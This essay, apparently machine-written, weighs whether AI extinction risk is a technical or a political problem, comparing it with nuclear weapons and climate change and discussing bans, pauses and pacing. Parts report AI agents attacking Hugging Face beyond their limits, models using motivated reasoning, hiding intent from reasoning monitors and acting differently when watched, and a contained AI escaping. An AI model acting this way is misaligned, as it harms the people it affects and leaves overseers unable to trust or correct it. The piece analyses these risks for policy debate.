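# Not building advanced AI: is AI risk a technical problem or a political one?

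## The claim that AI is the one risk without a known solution

Catastrophic risk from advanced artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems kill a large part of humanity or permanently take control of its future. Malicious people could cause this by using AI as a weapon, but the worry that sets AI apart is that it could happen without a malicious user. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped develop the neural networks behind current AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. In remarks reported by MIT Sloan, he gave the usual explanation, arguing that more control helps with almost any task, so a system able to set its own intermediate goals may seek control that nobody meant it to have. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quotes his stronger claim that an AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people".

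Nobody can measure how likely this is. Hinton estimates a 10% to 20% risk of human extinction through AI within the next few decades. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called the figure "not grounded on science". In *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, Constantin (2026) reports Hinton's reply that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that people would not get on a bus if told it had a 10% chance of crashing. Huang has a point about the number, since no record of past cases supports it. But Hinton's comparison still holds, because a much smaller chance of a crash would also keep most passengers off the bus.

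Some of the people who build AI share the concern. In May 2023, hundreds of experts, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, signed a one-sentence statement asking the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war" (Fortune, 2023). In September 2026, the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and turn out safe, warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

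### Alignment, and why it counts as unsolved

Alignment is the technical problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), divides it into two parts in *An Alien Mind*. "Goal alignment" is whether a system tries to accomplish the goal someone sets it, and "value alignment" is whether it holds to a set of general principles when instructions are unclear or conflict, or when the situation is strange or hostile. He thinks value alignment matters more in the long run. Value alignment has to hold whether or not the system believes people are watching.

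The difficulty starts with how developers make these systems. They repeat a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times instead of specifying the behaviour directly, and nobody can fully describe how the resulting system works overall. Training rewards good behaviour in the situations it covers, but people then use the system in others. No satisfactory theory predicts how the trained behaviour will carry over, and Pachocki doubts that anyone will produce one soon without help from more powerful AI.

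Developers mainly use two methods in the meantime, and both have known weaknesses. One is to score a model's actions against a written specification and reward the ones that fit. This works well on average but fails in situations the scoring didn't cover. Pachocki gives the example of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents followed a rule against deceiving people into giving them access, but violated other limits that the same values should have covered. The other method is to steer a model toward the examples of good behavior in the human writing it has learned from. Further training on very hard objectives can undo this by teaching the model motivated reasoning, in which it adjusts its good-sounding thoughts until they permit whatever achieves the goal.

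If training cannot guarantee good behaviour, developers can still try to detect bad behaviour. OpenAI has mainly relied on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. It avoids rewarding or punishing that reasoning, so that the model gains nothing by hiding its intentions there. Pachocki reports that this approach is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI does have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing it out.

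Pachocki concludes that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to go on scaling at full speed for much longer. He is judging the pace of development as well as the science, and the same essay describes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as significantly better aligned than the model before it. Still, the admission does not help his employer sell its systems. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, the safety researcher David Dalrymple similarly finds current models more aligned than he had anticipated, yet the low end of his range for the probability of an existential catastrophe is 5%. The article's explanation is that researchers have been working "on easy mode", with models that are not really superhuman. Pachocki now sees machine intelligence starting to exceed that of humans, so alignment may be about to get harder.

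### Hinton's comparison with climate change

Many people contrast AI with nuclear war and climate change. Governments know roughly how to end those dangers, by giving up warheads and fossil fuels, but they lack the will to do it. With AI, the argument goes, political will would not be enough, because nobody could tell a willing government what to do.

Hinton made the best-known version of the comparison with climate change in May 2023. In an interview for Reuters' *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'* (2023), he called climate change a huge risk but said it was easy to recommend what to do about it. If "you just stop burning carbon", eventually things will be okay. For AI, he said, "it's not at all clear what you should do". He told a conference audience that week, "I'm not sure there is a solution" (Daniel, *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*,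 2023).

At the time, thousands of people, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in developing systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Hinton shared their fear but rejected a pause as "utterly unrealistic". In other appearances that week, collected by Daniel, Hinton argued that China would not stop if the United States did, and that AI promised so much benefit that development should continue, with comparable resources going into safety.

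"Stop burning carbon" is an instruction to abstain, and there is an equally short one for AI: do not build systems that nobody knows how to control. Following it requires no theory of how training carries over to new situations. Hinton's remark about China is a forecast of what states will agree to. An equally gloomy forecast could be made about coal, yet he still treats stopping as the known solution to climate change. His remark about benefits gives a reason for wanting AI, but fossil fuels have benefits too. AI therefore looks like the one risk without a known solution only to someone who takes its development as given and does not do the same for burning carbon.

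Hinton himself later backed a version of not building advanced AI. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, released by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute on 22 October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers would build it "safely and controllably", and the public firmly supported going ahead. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names him among the backers, as does the institute's own list, alongside Bengio and figures as far apart politically as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The statement has since gathered more than 71,000 signatures.

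Hinton may have changed his mind less than his signature suggests. The 2023 letter concerned the next generation of models, while the 2025 statement concerns a kind of system that did not yet exist, so a person can consistently oppose halting the first and favour forbidding the second. He can also support a ban without expecting one. The Logic's *AI can’t be slowed down, Hinton says* reports that he thinks a global slowdown is no longer feasible because the financial incentives against it are too strong. 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese-language write-up of an interview of 6 October 2026, reports him again saying that AI will not stop and that its risks are no reason to refuse to use it.

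But he now has measures to recommend. In the October interview he wanted developers of frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, to prove to an independent assessor that their systems are safe before release, as drug companies must with a new medicine. A week later, as Constantin reports, he and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI models able to hack and to record containment failures. These measures are political, but they partly depend on the missing science, because an assessor has to know what would count as proof that a system is safe. An assessor who does not know can still refuse approval, which for that system amounts to abstention, at least from release.

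### Whether politicians must understand alignment first

One reply to the objection is that the politics of AI differ from those of carbon because so few people understand the AI problem. An early version of this argument appeared on the discussion forum LessWrong in January 2018. *A model I use when making plans to reduce AI x-risk* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) advised readers to prefer technical solutions to political or societal ones, because humanity seems to make far more progress in engineering and mathematics than in macroeconomics or international relations. The author admitted to having nothing strong to back this up.

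One commenter responded by pointing to nuclear war, which is fundamentally a problem of international relations and which the commenter considered the best-managed existential risk so far. Others doubted that it had been managed well, since people can only look back on the record if the world survived, which makes survival alone little evidence of good management. One of them cited Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be false, as a sign that luck did more than institutions to prevent nuclear war.

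Someone then pointed out that politicians and the public could see what a nuclear weapon does, whereas not even all AI researchers understand alignment, and argued that this difference by itself "probably excludes the possibility of a direct political solution". Someone replied much later that the obstacle was real but not permanent, because books, outreach and research can change how well people understand the danger. They also questioned how obvious the nuclear danger had been. The threat to humanity as a whole comes mainly from nuclear winter, the global cooling that could follow a large nuclear war, and scientists needed models to discover it. Their finding reached Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev and, according to Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, influenced both to reduce their arsenals.

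That is one case, and both leaders had other reasons to disarm. But the reply seems right, partly because forbidding superintelligence takes far less understanding of alignment than solving the problem does. A legislator only has to believe that such a system could be lethal and that its makers do not know how to control it. Pachocki's sentence about the state of the field conveys most of the second point.

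It is less clear that enough legislators will come to believe this. When Pachocki asked governments to make international coordination on AI a top priority, the writer Robin Sloan agreed that it was needed but despaired of the politics. In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) wrote that the subject has "absolutely no political red meat whatsoever" and that its questions of alignment and control might as well be experimental poetry. Still, some legislators are paying attention. Hinton addressed a briefing for US senators at the Capitol on 16 September 2026. By 虎嗅网's account, he came away slightly more optimistic, but noted that senators who attend such a meeting already care more than most and do not represent Congress as a whole. In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI wrote the *UK ASI Draft Bill* with the support of a parliamentary lawyer, and sympathetic lawmakers are to introduce it in Parliament.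 The bill would prohibit the development of superintelligence in the UK, restrict its precursors, and start the country toward negotiating an international agreement. It is a long way from becoming law, but it puts the political remedy in terms a legislature could vote on.

### What it means for money and talent

The dispute bears on what a donor should fund and what a capable graduate should work on. If knowledge is what's missing to bring the risk down to an acceptable level, one more alignment researcher is worth more than one more lobbyist, who would have nothing definite to lobby for. If agreement is what's missing, the lobbyist has a clear request to make, and the field may have been training the wrong people. The 2018 post favored technical work, but a commenter pointed out a flaw in its reasoning. The alternative to alignment research is activism or lobbying, so slow progress in political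 theory is weak evidence about which to choose.

The *Scientific American* opinion article *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* rejects the technical route altogether. It argues that nobody can understand or predict a system smarter than people, so research can offer only a probability of safety, not a guarantee. Engineers offer only probabilities for aircraft and dams too, so the argument also needs the premise that no achievable probability would be good enough when everyone's life is at stake. Pachocki leans partly toward the technical route. He observes that advances in alignment have mostly come from general advances in AI, and OpenAI plans to build an automated researcher to work on alignment. He would combine this with coordinated slowdowns where confidence in safety falls behind.

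Technical success might also do little good by itself. One participant in the 2018 discussion described an AI that only answers questions and has no other access to the world. Suppose researchers could ensure that such a system would not try to escape. The world would be no safer if some owners had reasons to let it out, and many would, because a system that can act is more useful to a business or an army than one that can only advise.

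A donor can agree that abstention would work and still fund alignment research because no government seems likely to abstain. That choice rests on a prediction about governments. Someone equally pessimistic about climate politics would fund machines that remove carbon from the air, but would still think we know how to stop climate change.

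## What counts as a technical or a political solution

The idea that a danger can lack a technical solution predates the worry about AI and comes from the study of nuclear weapons. In June 1945, a month before the first atomic test, a committee of scientists on the bomb project in Chicago, formed by the Nobel laureate James Franck, warned the US Secretary of War about what would follow. Its members included Leo Szilard, one of the first scientists to advocate developing an atomic bomb (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). The *Franck Report* (1945) said that science had often supplied protection against the weapons it made possible but could not promise it this time, and that safety from nuclear weapons could "come only from the political organization of the world".

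### The arms race as a dilemma

Nineteen years later, Jerome Wiesner, who had been President Kennedy's science adviser, and Herbert York, who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory and then research and engineering at the Pentagon, reached the same view in *National Security and the Nuclear Test Ban* (Wiesner and York, 1964). They pointed out that American military power had grown steadily since the Second World War while the country's security had shrunk. By their estimate, a Soviet attack would have caused millions of American casualties in the early 1950s, tens of millions later in that decade, and perhaps 100 million by 1964. They concluded that "this dilemma has no technical solution", and that looking for one in science and technology alone would make things worse.

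Much of their case was about why defence fails. In the Battle of Britain, the defenders won by shooting down no more than a tenth of the attacking force. At that rate, a German bomber delivered about ten loads of high explosive before being shot down, which was too few to cripple the country. An attacker can easily have ten thermonuclear missiles for every important target and needs only one to arrive, so a defence that stops 90% still loses. The defenders also start late, because they can't design a system until they know something about the weapon it has to stop. The United States had been developing Nike-Zeus, a rocket meant to protect 50 to 70 of its biggest cities by shooting down approaching warheads. Engineers working on offensive missiles came up with decoys and multiple warheads, and the government abandoned Nike-Zeus before deploying it. Even on schedule, it would not have covered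 much of the population until the end of the 1960s, and it was meant to stop the missiles of the early 1960s.

Wiesner and York looked to treaties for a solution. The accumulated explosive power of nuclear tests had doubled every three years from 1945 until 1963, when the partial test ban stopped explosions in the atmosphere, the oceans and space, and the total levelled off. They admitted that the ban only moderated the arms race, but hoped it would lead to a ban on all tests, and that the inspections a full ban required would build enough confidence for "actual disarmament".

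The biologist Garrett Hardin turned Wiesner and York's phrase into a general category in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), which opens by quoting them. He defined a technical solution as one that needs a change only in the techniques of the natural sciences and asks for little or no change in people's values or morals. He compared a problem without one to trying to win at tic-tac-toe against an opponent who plays perfectly. A player can't win by playing better, but can cheat or refuse to play. Hardin's best-known example was a pasture open to everyone, where each herder gains by adding another animal and all of them together ruin the grass. For such cases, he proposed coercion that the people affected agree on among themselves.

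Nuclear weapons were the original example of a danger that technology could not remove, and people who contrast them with AI now treat them as a danger with a known solution. These views are consistent, because disarmament is a political solution and Wiesner and York denied that there was a technical one. But it means that nuclear weapons never had a technical solution, which is the standard AI is now failing to meet.

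Handing a problem to politics doesn't solve it either. In *The Tragedy of the Commons Revisited*, Crowe (1969) replied that Hardin had assumed that people can find a common measure for weighing very different values, that they can agree on coercion and make it work, and that the agencies they set up will go on protecting the common good. Crowe doubted all three assumptions. Public outcry leads to the creation of a regulator, the public is reassured and stops paying attention, and the industry gradually captures the agency, which may end up recruiting its staff from the companies it regulates. Crowe listed atomic war among the problems that have no technical solution and "no current political solutions".

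People who call disarmament the solution to nuclear war usually mean that it would work if every state did it, while people who say a ban on superintelligence is no solution usually mean that states won't agree to one. Both may be right, but they are using different standards. If a solution only has to work when everyone adopts it, nuclear war and superintelligence both have one. If it also has to be something governments would sign today, nuclear war has no solution either, as Crowe thought in 1969.

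### Weinberg's case for technological fixes

Alvin Weinberg, director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government nuclear research centre, was more hopeful about technology as a way around politics. According to Johnston's *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (2018), he coined the term "technological fix" in 1965. Such a fix either removes a social problem without requiring people to change their attitudes, or changes the problem so that it is easier to resolve. Weinberg's *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966) gives safer cars as an example. A campaign for careful driving has to persuade millions of people, whereas a car that protects its occupants in a severe crash works even if the driver is drunk.

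Weinberg thought technological problems were easier than social ones partly because fewer people have to make a decision. In an earlier lecture, *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), he noted that once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy, mobilising the Manhattan Project was relatively simple. By this measure, forgoing superintelligence looks more like a technological problem than a social one, because only a few companies and governments can build frontier AI. Ending carbon emissions, by contrast, changes how billions of people travel and heat their homes.

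He also thought that technological success was easy to recognise. A hydrogen bomb, for example, either goes off or does not. Failure could be clear too, as when the United States spent about a billion dollars finding out that a nuclear-powered aircraft was too difficult to be worth pursuing. For alignment, nobody has an equally plain test of whether a system smarter than its makers will do what they intend, and building one to find out could be fatal.

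Weinberg's boldest example was the hydrogen bomb, which he called the nearest thing to a quick fix for war because it frightened leaders into caution without making them better people. Wiesner and York had thought the same weapons reduced security. They could both be right, since a bomb can make war less likely but far worse if it happens. But they disagreed about civil defence. Weinberg thought that protecting civilians would help stabilise the balance between nuclear powers. Wiesner and York had argued that the other side's planners would have to treat a massive shelter programme as a sign of a coming first strike. They also expected fallout shelters to lead to blast shelters, and eventually to shelters in which people lived and worked.

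Weinberg was enthusiastic about technological fixes, but he conceded that they tend to be incomplete, often replace one social problem with another, and require a social decision to put into effect. "Technology will never replace social engineering," he wrote, though it could buy time.

Alignment would be a technological fix by his definition, because it would let companies and states go on pursuing powerful AI. It also has the weaknesses he admitted. Every developer able to build a dangerous system would have to use it, including those who found it slow or expensive. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Nielsen argues that the fundamental danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the power it would confer, whether or not it escapes control. If so, successful alignment would leave much of the risk in place. Nielsen adds that much alignment work speeds progress toward catastrophic capabilities.

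### The objection, premise by premise

The objection to the claim that AI alone lacks a known solution can now take the form of a short argument:

1. A risk is technically blocked only if no joint choice open to people with today's knowledge would remove it.
2. Dismantling nuclear weapons and ending carbon emissions are such choices.
3. Not building advanced AI is such a choice too.
4. So AI risk is not technically blocked in that sense.

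The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them or use "technically blocked" in another sense.

The definition says "joint" because if one country stops on its own, the danger from the others remains, for AI as for carbon. "Open" means that people are able to make the choice and know how to carry it out. A critic could object that a choice nobody will ever make is not really open, but under that stricter reading nuclear risk would have no political solution either, since no nuclear power is close to giving up its last warhead. A critic could also return to Hardin's sense, in which a problem lacks a technical solution if better technique alone won't solve it. Nuclear weapons were his first example. Under either meaning, AI risk and nuclear risk are classified the same way.

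The premise about weapons and emissions is easy to accept if "remove" means reducing a risk to an acceptable level. The United States and Russia have dismantled tens of thousands of warheads, so they know how to do it, but even after dismantling the rest they would still know how to build new ones. Ending emissions would likewise leave the carbon dioxide that is already in the air. The commonly cited solution to climate change is a planned withdrawal from fossil fuels over decades, because farming and transport still depend on them.

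Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, called not building advanced AI a basic and obvious enough response to deserve at least some consideration. People who fear that someone will build a machine that seizes control of the world can try to build a safer one sooner, or try to prevent such machines from being built at all. Refraining from training a model requires no new science. One weakness of this approach is that nobody knows exactly which system would be the first dangerous one, and therefore exactly where to stop. But people can stop early without knowing the exact threshold, at a level of capability they have already lived with.

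Not building advanced AI may even require less scientific progress than the milder options do. Krueger argues this in *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it*, setting political obstacles aside. If countries keep building powerful AI under agreed rules, they need tests that distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones, and no set of tests can yet show that an AI will not "go rogue". Stopping doesn't depend on such tests, but by stopping Krueger means something drastic, an international treaty that dismantles the supply chain for AI chips.

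Manheim, in *Treaties, regulations and research can be complements*, largely agreed with Krueger but objected to setting the approaches against each other, since they rely on overlapping capacities and deal with different classes of problems. That seems right, because a political remedy can still require technical work. Even a pure ban needs some technical judgment about what it covers, just as a disarmament treaty needs people who understand warheads.

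Nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely, but the four-step argument shows that this doesn't mean nobody knows what would remove the danger. The argument doesn't make governments any more likely to agree to a halt.

### Stopping and making safe

People can deal with most dangerous activities either by stopping them or by continuing and trying to remove the danger. The table shows both options for five risks that people create and one that they don't.

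| Risk | Abstention | Making the activity safe |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Disarmament | Missile defence, which has not worked against a realistic attack |
| Fossil fuels | Stop burning them | Capturing the carbon dioxide, which works but only on a tiny scale so far |
| Risky pathogen research | Don't do the experiments | Secure laboratories, which make accidents rarer but do not rule them out |
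| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Stop making them, as countries almost entirely have | No known way to release them harmlessly |
| Advanced AI | Don't build it | Alignment, unsolved for systems smarter than people |
| Asteroid impact | None | Deflection, which NASA has tried on a small asteroid |

People who claim that AI is the exception judge nuclear weapons and fossil fuels by whether we know what to stop doing, but judge AI by whether we know how to make it safe. We know what to stop doing for all five of the risks that people create, and several of the activities behind them are hard to make safe.

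Missile defence is the clearest case. The United States has worked on it for more than 65 years and spent about $400 billion. In the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a group of physicists and engineers found that no system developed so far had proved effective against a realistic threat from intercontinental missiles. They studied an easy version of the problem, in which North Korea launches one missile or ten in quick succession, and left out the far larger Russian and Chinese forces. They still expected American capabilities to stay low for the next 15 years. Lamb and Grego, two leaders of that study, have since assessed the much more ambitious shield that the Trump administration wants in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (2026).

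The physicists explained that a missile defence protects decisively only when it is nearly perfect, because even one warhead on a city is a catastrophe. But even an imperfect defence immediately gives Russia and China a reason to build more missiles, in case it ever works. Wiesner and York had worried that shelters would provoke much the same reaction.

Missile defence is one way to make nuclear weapons safer. Another is to fit warheads with locks that stop unauthorised people from arming them, which reduces the risk of an accident but protects nobody from a deliberate attack. Alignment differs somewhat from missile defence because engineers design the AI system themselves and no rival is designing it to defeat them. But the claim about AI is still partly right, because nobody can say how well alignment will work for systems well beyond human ability, whereas a laboratory can at least estimate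 how often its containment fails.

An asteroid on course for Earth is different, because human activity doesn't cause the danger and people can't end it by stopping what they are doing. If astronomers in 1900 had found one due to strike in ten years, no government could have stopped it, however determined. A risk like that is technically blocked. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour, so with enough warning governments might now be able to do something. But for most of history, the usual description of AI as a danger that political will cannot reduce would have fitted an asteroid far better than it fits AI.

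AI risk could become a technical problem. If an uncontrolled superintelligence were already running and could keep itself running, it would be too late to decide not to build one, and people would need knowledge they don't have.

### Whether abstention is too cheap to count

The problem with calling abstention a solution is that it would remove every danger that people create. More than a million people die on the roads each year, and those deaths would stop if nobody drove, but nobody calls that the solution to road deaths. A critic can therefore say that "don't build it" is no solution for AI either, and that pointing to this option shows only that people make AI. *My thoughts on AI safety*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, makes a related complaint about the attitude behind abstention. It argues that a species so afraid of existential risk that it never invented anything would have stayed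 hunter-gatherers for fear that agriculture would kill it. The post does grant that a superintelligence might kill everyone.

The critic is right that an instruction to stop is not a worthwhile solution merely because it would work. But "just stop burning carbon" is also an instruction to stop. If such an instruction is too trivial to count as a solution for AI, it doesn't count for climate change either, and Hinton can't use climate change as his example of a problem with a known solution.

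Someone defending the comparison has a better answer, which is that people can end emissions and still have electricity by getting it from sunlight, wind or uranium. Likewise, people could give up ozone-depleting chemicals and keep refrigeration because chemists found replacements. Cars are harder to replace, which helps explain why telling everyone to stop driving sounds absurd. On this view, abstention counts as a solution when people can get most of what they wanted by other means.

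AI may partly pass that test. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith lists several ways to get the benefits of superintelligent AI without building the superintelligent agents people worry about. People could use AI that does not act as an agent, AI that is very good at some tasks and poor at others, or agents that run fast but are only somewhat better than humans. They could also enhance human thinking directly, for example with brain-computer interfaces. He grants that these could be slower or more expensive. Some are speculative, and none is as proven a substitute as solar panels. But narrow AI tools already exist, so people could give up superintelligence and still get some of what they want from AI.

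The size of the danger matters too. Transformer observes that even Dalrymple's low figure of 5%, taken as a chance of human extinction, would be higher than some estimates of the combined risk from nuclear war, climate change and engineered pandemics. With about eight billion people alive, that is an expected 400 million deaths, more than three centuries of road deaths at the current rate. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million gets an expected 8,000 deaths, about as many as occur on the roads in two or three days, and might reasonably find abstention as silly for AI as it is for cars.

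Nobody can check either figure, and a full comparison would have to include the lives that AI might save. But whether abstention is a trivial answer depends heavily on how likely the catastrophe is. People who call AI a more urgent threat than climate change have already taken a position on that likelihood, so they can't easily dismiss abstention the way they would dismiss a ban on driving.

### Whether the goal is to have AI

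Another reply is that not building advanced AI would avert the danger, but that this is not the only goal. People also want superintelligence for what it might do, such as curing diseases and ending poverty, and nobody knows how to build it safely.

Carlsmith separates two goals, "safety" and "benefits". Safety means avoiding a loss of control, in which AI systems seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended, and end up as the dominant actors on the planet. Benefits means that some people could get the main good things superintelligence offers, even if they choose not to. He calls it a victory if humanity achieves both, and a "costly non-failure" if it achieves safety without the benefits. He thinks humanity should accept a costly non-failure if necessary.

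Carlsmith then distinguishes three ways of not failing. People avoid the alignment problem if they never build superintelligent agents. They handle it if they build such agents and keep control of them but cannot safely use their main abilities, perhaps because they can trust the agents only with mathematics or only inside a very restrictive environment. They solve it if they build the agents and can safely use those abilities. By this account the world is currently avoiding the problem, though he adds that this may not last much longer.

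If the goal is to solve the problem in Carlsmith's sense, the obstacle for AI is technical, because nobody today knows how to do it. But a fair comparison then needs an equally demanding goal for the other risks. Nobody knows how to keep burning coal at today's rate without warming the planet, or how to keep thousands of warheads ready to fire with no chance of a nuclear war. The governments that own those warheads want their deterrents at least as much as AI companies want superintelligence.

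Carlsmith does give one reason to treat AI differently. The benefits of superintelligence he cares about most are what he calls transition benefits, meaning safe help with the arrival of advanced AI itself. A superintelligence under control could design safer successors, improve coordination between governments and companies, or warn that going further would be unsafe. Coal-fired power stations offer no comparable help with climate change. Giving up superintelligence would therefore remove a possible tool against AI risk, and perhaps against other catastrophes.

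This means that not building advanced AI gives up more than a simple comparison with coal suggests. But advanced AI helps only if someone can control it, so its usefulness is a weak reason to build it before anybody knows how to do that. Carlsmith also thinks AI short of full superintelligence could radically improve the safety situation, and a ban on superintelligence wouldn't have to rule out such AI.

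The Chicago scientists faced a similar choice in 1945. The simplest form of control they could think of was to ration uranium ore so tightly that no country could separate enough material for bombs. This would have ruled out nuclear power, but countries could still have produced radioactive materials for science, industry and engineering, which the scientists thought preserved the main benefits of the field. The other option was to allow unlimited production and keep exact accounts of every pound of uranium. That would have kept nuclear power but required more trust. The scientists wanted controls to leave as much freedom for peaceful uses as the world's safety allowed, but they still counted rationing as a solution to the danger of bombs, even though it meant giving up nuclear power.

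### Weapons that exist and systems that do not

Nuclear weapons already exist, so disarmament means persuading governments to destroy things they own and rely on. Superintelligence does not exist yet, so no military plans or electricity supplies depend on it, and abstaining would not take away anything people already have. In this respect, abstention looks easier for AI than for either nuclear weapons or fossil fuels. It could still cause a large loss, because people might go without cures that a superintelligence would have discovered.

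Disarmament has the advantage that a state can finish it by dismantling its last warhead, even though it could later build another. Forgoing superintelligence is a continuing commitment that may become harder to keep over time. Krueger expects that as chip manufacturing advances, a dangerous amount of computing power will become easier to acquire and harder for others to notice. He sees this as a reason to dismantle chip factories as well as stop the research. That would bring back some of the difficulty of disarmament, because the factories already exist.

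The Chicago scientists were also writing about a weapon that nobody had yet tested. They warned that a race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration". They thought America would have the best chance of an agreement on control by first showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island, and offering to renounce its use if other countries did the same. Governments had a few weeks after the report to stop before there were any arsenals to dismantle, but they did not, and the United States dropped the bomb on Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August. The Soviet Union had its own by 1949, roughly as soon as the scientists had predicted.

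## What "not building" would mean in practice

People who propose not building advanced AI mean very different things. One company has promised to wait two weeks before using each new model for certain research, while the most drastic proposals would dismantle the factories that make AI chips. Whether a measure counts as abstention depends on what it forbids, who has to obey it and when it ends.

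### Pacing

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, wants companies to slow AI development without stopping it. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) set out a plan with three steps. First, each frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, so that the evaluators can check whether it keeps its safety commitments and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its competitors did. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

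None of these steps forbids anyone from building superintelligence. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In November, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*), though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

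The November essay also outlines a US law. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model and submit to outside testing, and the government could block a model's training or internal use as well as its release. The most specific part is a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Amodei treats this as a matter of degree. Companies have for years used models for tasks such as writing code that filters data. In the extreme case, a model would build its successor without human intervention or understanding, and the successor would do the same. To keep development short of that extreme, the law would impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days when nobody could use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. A government agency could extend the wait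 substantially.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version on its own, as an experiment. It has also postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to improve alignment. The company would wait longer if necessary.

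Some readers doubted that the pause was a real sacrifice. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post sharing the news, one commenter asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. The announcement is consistent with both accounts.

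### How much time a waiting period buys

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has simulated these measures in its own model of AI progress to estimate what they would achieve. Lifland (2026) reports the results in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The simulations track two milestones. At the first, AI matches the best human AI researchers and fully automates their work. At the second, it can automate nearly all white-collar work.

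A wait of 60 to 90 days delays the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if adopted throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, delays the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. Postponing pretraining by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, assuming the company's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks that estimate is slightly too low.

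All of these figures are medians of wide ranges. The simulation also favors the legal waiting period by assuming that the period starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, whereas Amodei would apply it only to models with significantly greater capabilities.

Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He may be right about the race, though a delay can erase much of a company's lead and still barely change when dangerous AI arrives. But in September he wrote that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. By Lifland's estimates, even the legal waiting period would provide less than six months of that time. An agency might extend that period, and nobody has been able to check the group's model against a real case of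 AI automating its own development.

The mathematician Olle Häggström objects to slowing down instead of stopping. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon, in fog so thick that the driver has no idea where the edge is, and says the driver needs to stop the car. In September he described Amodei's plan as slowing down to about 50 km/h, but after reading the sequel he decided that 85 would have been more accurate (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). He supposes that Anthropic will build six more generations of Claude before it can no longer stop its AI from taking control. With a 14-day delay for each, the world gains 84 days.

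Slowing down helps if researchers can use the extra time to find out where the danger lies. Amodei thinks they can now learn a great deal from current models. He says a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the dangers of advanced AI on the models of the time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But Häggström is right that slowing down is not abstention, since developers are still heading toward the danger. Pacing is a political measure meant to allow time for a technical remedy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that this assumes competent work and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable.

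Some people use "pacing" more broadly. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as moderating when AIs above a given capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. The delay could be two weeks or thirty years. Lifland himself wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China proved determined to race, he would want the work to resume, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing.

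### Pauses and conditional halts

A pause is a temporary form of not building. The 2023 open letter called on AI labs to pause for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. A draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes these terms. No lab agreed to them. Kahn (2026), Fortune's AI editor, reported in August that OpenAI had paused training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. This may be the longest pause on record at a leading company.

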